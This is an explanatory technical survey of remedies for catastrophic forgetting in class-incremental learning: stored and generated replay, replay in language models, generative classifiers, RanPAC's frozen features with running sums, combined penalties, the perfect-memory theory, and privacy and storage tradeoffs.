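A class-incremental learning method has to protect old knowledge, train cross-task discrimination and allow recalibration on past tasks. Penalty methods only protect old knowledge, because the other two requirements depend on having information about old inputs after new classes arrive. Other methods retain this information by storing old examples, generating imitations of them or keeping statistics about them.

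### Replay trains the missing comparisons

Replay puts stored photographs of cats in the same batches as new photographs of dogs. If old examples make up a share $p$ of the training data, the loss is

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}},$$

as Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) write it in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. EWC has the same structure but puts a quadratic estimate in place of $L_{\text{old}}$. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, show how close the two can be. Near the old weights, the average rise in the loss on replayed data is roughly

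$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta^*),$$

which is the EWC penalty with the full Fisher table instead of its diagonal. Replay keeps measuring the actual loss however far the weights move. In class-incremental learning, it also scores old photographs against the new classes.

The photograph of a cat has scores of 3 for cat, 1 for chicken, 4 for dog and 0.5 for duck. Once it is in the batch, a step of size 1 on the scores raises the cat score by 0.75 and lowers the dog score by 0.69. The gradient also reaches the feature extractor, so the network can learn features that separate cats from dogs even if neither task needed them.

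The same gradient recalibrates the outputs. Each class has an offset that is added to its score on every image. The average gradient for this offset is the average probability the network gives the class minus the class's share of the training examples. Training stops changing the offset when the two match, so with equal numbers of cats and dogs, neither class has an advantage. Lesort (2020) likewise writes in the doctoral thesis *Continual Learning* that replay lets a network re-evaluate old data using new knowledge and compare data from different tasks.

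### Small stores and large ones

Training rarely includes as many images of each old class as of each new one. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a common choice is to store 20 of them, so new images outnumber old ones by 25 to 1 per class. A network that learned this mixture perfectly would score each new class higher relative to each old one by $\ln 25$, or about 3.2, than a network trained on equal numbers. Drawing equal numbers from each class for every batch removes this bias, but then each stored image appears 25 times as often as each new one, and the network overfits to the stored images.

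In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of enlarging the store. They trained a ResNet-32 on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Average accuracy without task label (%) | 4% of old images kept | 16% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| Replay with BiC | 53.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| Replay with weight-norm alignment | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
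| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

With 20 stored images per class, weight-norm alignment adds almost 13 points, which means that much of the problem with a small store is an imbalance between the scores for old and new classes. When 40% of the old images are stored, neither bias correction helps, so a large enough store makes a separate correction unnecessary.

A large store makes the network learn new tasks less well. If batches come at random from the new data and the store together, new images make up 74% of the mixture at the tenth task when the store holds 4% of the old data, but only 12% when it holds 80%. Cho and colleagues' method, Weight Space Consolidation, is designed to restore some of the network's ability to learn new tasks. Shortly after a task begins, it ranks the weights by the strength and consistency of their recent gradients, leaves the top 20%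 unchanged and moves the rest halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the remaining training, which improves stability. When the store holds 40% of the old data, the method gains about 3 points over plain replay.

Cho and colleagues found that retraining from scratch on the same stored data did worse than plain replay at 40% storage (70.0% against 71.6%) but better at 80% (78.9% against 75.7%). Continuing from the old network is therefore most useful when the store is large enough to represent old tasks but too small for a new network to learn them from scratch.

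### Replay in language models

Language models seem to need much less old data, at least in short training runs. Bethune and colleagues pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and then trained them on up to 30 million tokens from one of 12 domains. Mixing in just 1% of the original data almost stopped the loss on that data from rising, with little effect on how well the models learned the new domain. Their fitted formula for the old loss after training is

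$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^\beta}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^\alpha} + E,$$

where $L_{\text{old}}^0$ is the loss before training, $D$ is the amount of new data, $N$ is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants for each domain. In this formula, replay works like extra model size. For scientific papers, $B = 544$, so 1% of old data has the effect of making the model 6.4 times as large, which cuts the middle term to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, which are less like the original data, it cuts the term by a factor of about 28.

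Longer training runs usually use a larger share of replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10% replay preserves much of a model's original knowledge. *DACP* (2025), which adapts a model to summarising phone conversations, uses 25 billion tokens of general text and 25 billion from the new domain, a replay share of 50%. But replay can displace new material. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), raising the share from 0% to 50% reduced forgetting, but the model learned steadily less about medicine.

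Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replaying the best share of general text increased data efficiency on the new task by a factor of up to 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. The replay steps were taken from an earlier, general stage of training, so the model saw as much new data as before. That probably explains the difference from the medical result.

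The right share of old text also changes during training, because a model has forgotten nothing at the start. Thede and colleagues' method, Replay on Demand, scores each text by how much the model's loss on it exceeds a reference model's. The reference is a model trained only on the new domain for new text, and the model as it was when training began for old text. At each step, the model trains on the highest-scoring half of a pool of old and new text, so old text enters only after the model starts to forget it.

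Thede and colleagues tested this method on models with 4 to 35 billion weights. When a 12-billion-weight model learned legal text this way, its general loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a model trained with a fixed 10% replay share, which learned the legal text equally well. On German, the method settled on an average replay share of 24%. It requires extra computation for a specialist reference model and a scoring pass before every step.

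They also calculate how far ordinary practice is from the exact Bayesian update described earlier. For a model that has trained on 20 trillion tokens and now receives 5 billion new ones, the exact posterior would weight the old data about 4,000 times as heavily as the new. If replayed old data makes up 10% of the training mix, it gets only one-ninth the weight of the new data. Developers accept this loss of retention so that the model learns the new domain.

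These experiments provide good evidence that replay protects old knowledge but little evidence about cross-task discrimination, because the output vocabulary stays the same and a legal text is easy to recognise as legal. The image results are more informative on that point.

### Generated replay

Generated replay trains a second network to imitate the data. Before each new task, a frozen copy of this generator produces imitations of old images, and a frozen copy of the classifier labels them. Both networks then train on these imitations mixed with the new task's data. This provides the missing comparisons between classes from different tasks without storing the original images.

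The generator has the same problem as the classifier because it also learns the tasks in sequence. By the end of a five-task sequence, the network has copied the first task's images four times, each time from the previous copies. If each round lost 10% of the detail that distinguishes the classes, about 66% would remain. In a ten-task sequence, about 39% would remain after nine rounds.

Khademi Nori and Kim found that generated replay reached 91.12% accuracy on Split MNIST but only 18.13% on Split CIFAR-10, slightly below the 18.74% of sequential fine-tuning. The classifier even forgot distinctions within tasks, because the generated images were too poor to preserve them. They state that generated replay can be optimal only if the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly. Classification doesn't require that much accuracy, since a network can still learn to distinguish a 7 from a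 1 using blurry images. But generated photographs must be much more accurate than generated digits to be useful for replay.

Generating internal features is easier than generating pixels. Brain-inspired replay does this and scored 21.41% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 9.41% for replay of generated images. Both scores are far below that of joint training.

A language model is already a generator. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before new training, let it write text freely, and use that text for replay. They penalise changes in the model's predictions on this text:

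$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the new model $p_\theta$ gives the same probabilities as the old model $p_{\text{old}}$. Learning without Forgetting also trains the new model to match the old model's probabilities, but it uses new inputs, while the inputs here resemble old inputs.

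In a small test, a model learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort them and add them modulo 1,000, in that order. Without replay, it forgot each task as it learned the next, but it retained all four when it replayed samples it had generated itself. A 205-million-parameter model trained on general text and then on mathematics retained as much when it replayed its own samples as when it replayed real pretraining text.

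Chat models are harder to sample from because they learned to answer prompts rather than write them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages that looked like pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical trial report. Replaying these passages nearly eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a hardware description language.

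Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the divergence penalty. But with the ordinary next-word loss, this substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because predicting it was a new task. When the exact old data is missing, training the model to keep its old predictions on substitute text is therefore safer than training it to predict that text.

Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has little to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 17,000 tokens per weight, which left it with little spare capacity. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Most of their experiments used models of at most 46 million weights and added a single new task, so the method's behaviour over long sequences in large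 models is still uncertain.

### One model per class

A classifier can avoid the missing comparisons altogether by learning what each class looks like on its own. A generative classifier fits a separate density $p(x \mid k)$ to each class $k$, which describes how likely each input is to come from that class. Bayes' rule then gives the answer at test time:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,P(j)}.$$

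Suppose one feature follows a bell curve centred on 0 for cats and on 3 for dogs, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a value of 1, the cat curve has a height of 0.242 and the dog curve 0.054. If cats and dogs are equally common, a photograph with this value has an 82% probability of being a cat. Each curve can be fitted without photographs of the other animal.

Khademi Nori and Kim base their Feasibility Theorem on this. With a generative model, their table of pairwise losses reduces to one loss for each class, so no entry compares classes from different tasks. Minimizing each class's loss therefore minimizes the total, and a generative learner that prevents forgetting also prevents task confusion.

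The theorem guarantees the lowest loss that the chosen densities allow, but not correct answers. If a class consists of two separate clusters and the model can fit only a single bell curve, the best curve may still describe the class poorly. The theorem also assumes that learning one class does not change the models of the others.

Accurate densities can be compared without recalibration, unlike the confidences of separately trained classifiers, which may be on different scales. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so a cat model cannot assign high values to everything.

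Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) is a simple version. It represents each class by a bell curve in feature space, with its own average $\mu_k$ and a covariance table $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together. For equally common classes, comparing the curves comes down to comparing the scores

$$z_k = \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} x - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

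The method uses each new image to update the shared table and the average for that image's class, and can then discard the image. A more flexible version trains a generative network for each class and chooses the class whose network assigns the image the highest likelihood.

| Final accuracy (%) | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDA | 87.31 | 38.33 | 44.49 | 70.80 |
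| One generative network per class | 93.75 | 56.02 | 49.53 | 70.80 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

Both methods far outperform the penalty methods, which scored 8% to 10% on Split CIFAR-100 in the same comparison. But on CIFAR-10, even using a separate network for each class gives accuracy 26 points below joint training, while on CORe50 the gap is about 1 point. Better input features probably explain much of this difference, since SLDA can only draw straight boundaries between classes in the features it receives.

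The main objection to this approach is that the model grows with each new class. With 1,000 classes, the flexible version must store 1,000 networks and run all of them on each image. SLDA adds only one average per class, but it needs a suitable pretrained feature extractor.

### Frozen features and running sums

Large pretrained networks often provide such features. RanPAC, by McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), keeps one frozen and calculates the output layer directly instead of training it step by step:

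1. Run each image through the pretrained network to get its features.
2. Multiply the features by a fixed table of random numbers and replace negative results with zero. This produces a longer list $h$, which contains many random combinations of the features and makes the classes easier to separate with straight boundaries.
3. Add $hh^\top$ to a running table $G$, called the Gram matrix, and add $h$ to a running sum $c_k$ for the image's class. Then discard the image.
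4. At test time, give class $k$ the score $z_k = h^\top G^{-1}c_k$ and choose the highest.

These scores come from the output layer that is the least-squares fit to the labels of all the images so far. The sums are the same whatever order the images are added in, so the output layer is the same as if all the data had been available at once. It therefore cannot forget and has no bias towards recent classes.

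Lesort and colleagues' four points, which their own classifier got wrong without the task label, show how this supplies the missing comparisons. Leaving out the random step and using the points themselves as features, the Gram matrix after both tasks is

$$G = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The resulting scores classify all four points correctly without the label. For example, $x_0$ scores 0.45 for its own class and at most 0.19 for any other. The margin is smallest for $x_1$, which scores 0.12 for its own class and at most 0.01 for any other. The calculation never used points from both tasks at the same time, but $G$ contained enough information about the old points to keep the new class vectors from responding to them.

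On ImageNet-R, using the Gram matrix instead of the nearest class average raised training accuracy from 64% to 75%. Across seven class-incremental benchmarks, RanPAC's final error was 20% to 62% lower than that of earlier methods with the same pretrained transformer. With 2,000 random combinations, the Gram matrix holds 4 million numbers regardless of the number of tasks, and each class requires storing another 2,000.

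The method fails when the frozen features do not encode what distinguishes the classes. If they encode colour but not shape, white cats and white dogs have the same features, so random combinations of those features are also the same. Less extreme mismatches also hurt performance. McDonnell and colleagues found that the class averages for ImageNet-R were more than twice as strongly correlated with each other as those for the photographs used in pretraining.

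RanPAC can narrow such a gap by training a small adapter on the first task and then freezing it. That helps if later tasks resemble the first. If they need different features, the adapter has to change, and the stored sums no longer match its output. Recomputing the sums would require the old images, so a system that must keep improving its features needs replay.

### What a penalty adds to replay

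Replay provides the comparisons that penalties lack, so combining the two might give the benefits of both. This has worked most clearly with generated features, where adding the Synaptic Intelligence penalty to brain-inspired replay raised accuracy from 21.41% to 34.34% on Split CIFAR-100 and from 61.04% to 62.51% on CORe50. The penalty probably helps most when the generated features are poor imitations of real ones, because it preserves old weights that misleading examples would otherwise change.

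Combining a penalty with real stored examples gives mixed results. In Masana and colleagues' survey, adding EWC to stored images hurt on CIFAR-100 but helped on faces. A good set of stored images already provides a measure of the loss that EWC estimates, so the penalty can restrict learning without adding much information.

Karli and Fitzgerald used their robot policy to test whether a penalty could make up for gaps in the store. Replaying old demonstrations for only the ten tasks in the test gave a success rate of 68.6%, compared with 72.4% from replaying all of them, a difference that could be due to chance. When they replayed old demonstrations for only the five tasks with new data, success on the other five fell to 83.6%, compared with 90.0% when the replay covered all ten. Adding EWC did not reliably prevent this loss, and some versions retained the old skills early in training but lost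 them later.

Marek and colleagues' results show that penalties on outputs combine with replay more naturally than penalties on weights. An output penalty specifies what the network should output on an old input and lets the weights change in any way that preserves that output.

### How much an optimal learner must remember

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) ask what any method would need to avoid forgetting altogether. They let the researcher choose the criterion for forgetting, such as an average error below 5%. Each task then has a set of weight settings that meet the criterion. After $t$ tasks, an optimal learner must have weights in the intersection of all $t$ sets, whatever tasks arrive.

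Suppose a model has one weight. Task A can be solved with any value from 0 to 2, and training leaves the weight at 0.5. Task B needs a value from 1.8 to 4. A learner that stores A's whole range can move the weight to 1.9 and solve both tasks. If it stores only the value 0.5 and how strongly to penalize moving away from it, it has no way to check whether 1.9 still works for task A. It may stop below 1.8 and fail task B, or go past 2 and forget task A.

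The next task could require any part of the remaining set, so the learner has to remember all of it. More precisely, settings that pass and fail exactly the same tasks are interchangeable, and the learner must be able to recover at least one from each group that is still acceptable. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. The proof assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to tell any two groups apart.

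This result helps explain why replay is more reliable than penalties. With stored examples, the learner can approximate the old sets by measuring its error on those examples. A penalty relies on a shape for each set that is assumed in advance, and for a neural network that shape is usually wrong.

Perfect memory doesn't require keeping every example. With fixed features, RanPAC's sums are enough to compute the total squared error of any output layer on all the old data, which is all that perfect memory requires for that loss. It requires much more storage when the features can also change, because far more settings are then possible. Perfect memory must also hold for every allowed sequence of tasks, so a method can fall short of it and still forget little on ordinary sequences.

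The title's other claim is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. This claim is less convincing. In the paper's main example, a linear model must keep its error on every data point below a limit. If the learner has stored all these constraints, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which known algorithms solve efficiently. Finding the best weights for a neural network is hard in general, even when all the data is available at once.

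### Privacy and storage

The need for memory conflicts with two common reasons for not keeping data, both of which Knoblauch and colleagues mention. Some data is too sensitive to store for long, and some is too expensive to store.

Cho and colleagues reply that storage is now cheap compared with computation. By their figures, renting a machine with eight A100 processors costs over \$30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than \$25 a month. This argument is persuasive for a company with a data centre, but less so for a camera or phone with little memory.

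Replaying the data also takes computation. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) object in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that replaying all past experience only moves the difficulty into storage and computation that keep growing. A system that learns ten equal-sized tasks and replays all earlier data once with each new task processes 55 tasks' worth of data instead of 10. A fixed-size store avoids this growth but holds fewer examples of each class as classes are added. For example, a store of 2,000 images has room for 20 per class with 100 classes, but only 2 per class with 1,000.

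Even when storage is cheap, privacy rules can prevent replay, since a hospital that may not keep its X-rays cannot replay them. Public text can stand in for private text in some language models, as Marek and colleagues' experiment with substitute data suggests. Generated replay also avoids storing the originals, but a good generator may reproduce some of the examples it learned from. This adds little risk when a language model generates its own replay, because the model already contains the same information. Running sums over thousands of images reveal much less about any one of them, although the sum for a class with only one image describes that image.

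### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Protects old knowledge | Trains cross-task discrimination | Allows recalibration | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Partly | Only on new inputs | No | Old weights and importances |
| Replay of stored examples | Yes, if the store covers the old tasks | Yes | Yes, but a small store leaves a bias | Old examples |
| Generated replay | Only as well as the generator imitates old data | Yes, with good imitations | Yes, with good imitations | A generator, or a frozen copy of a language model |
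| One model per class | Yes | Not needed, since densities are compared at test time | Not needed if the densities are accurate | A model for every class |
| Frozen features with running sums | Yes | Yes, but only in the output layer | Yes, by recalculating the output layer | The pretrained network, a Gram matrix and a sum per class |
| Replay with a weight penalty | Sometimes better than replay alone | Yes, through replay | Yes, through replay | Examples or a generator, plus old weights and importances |
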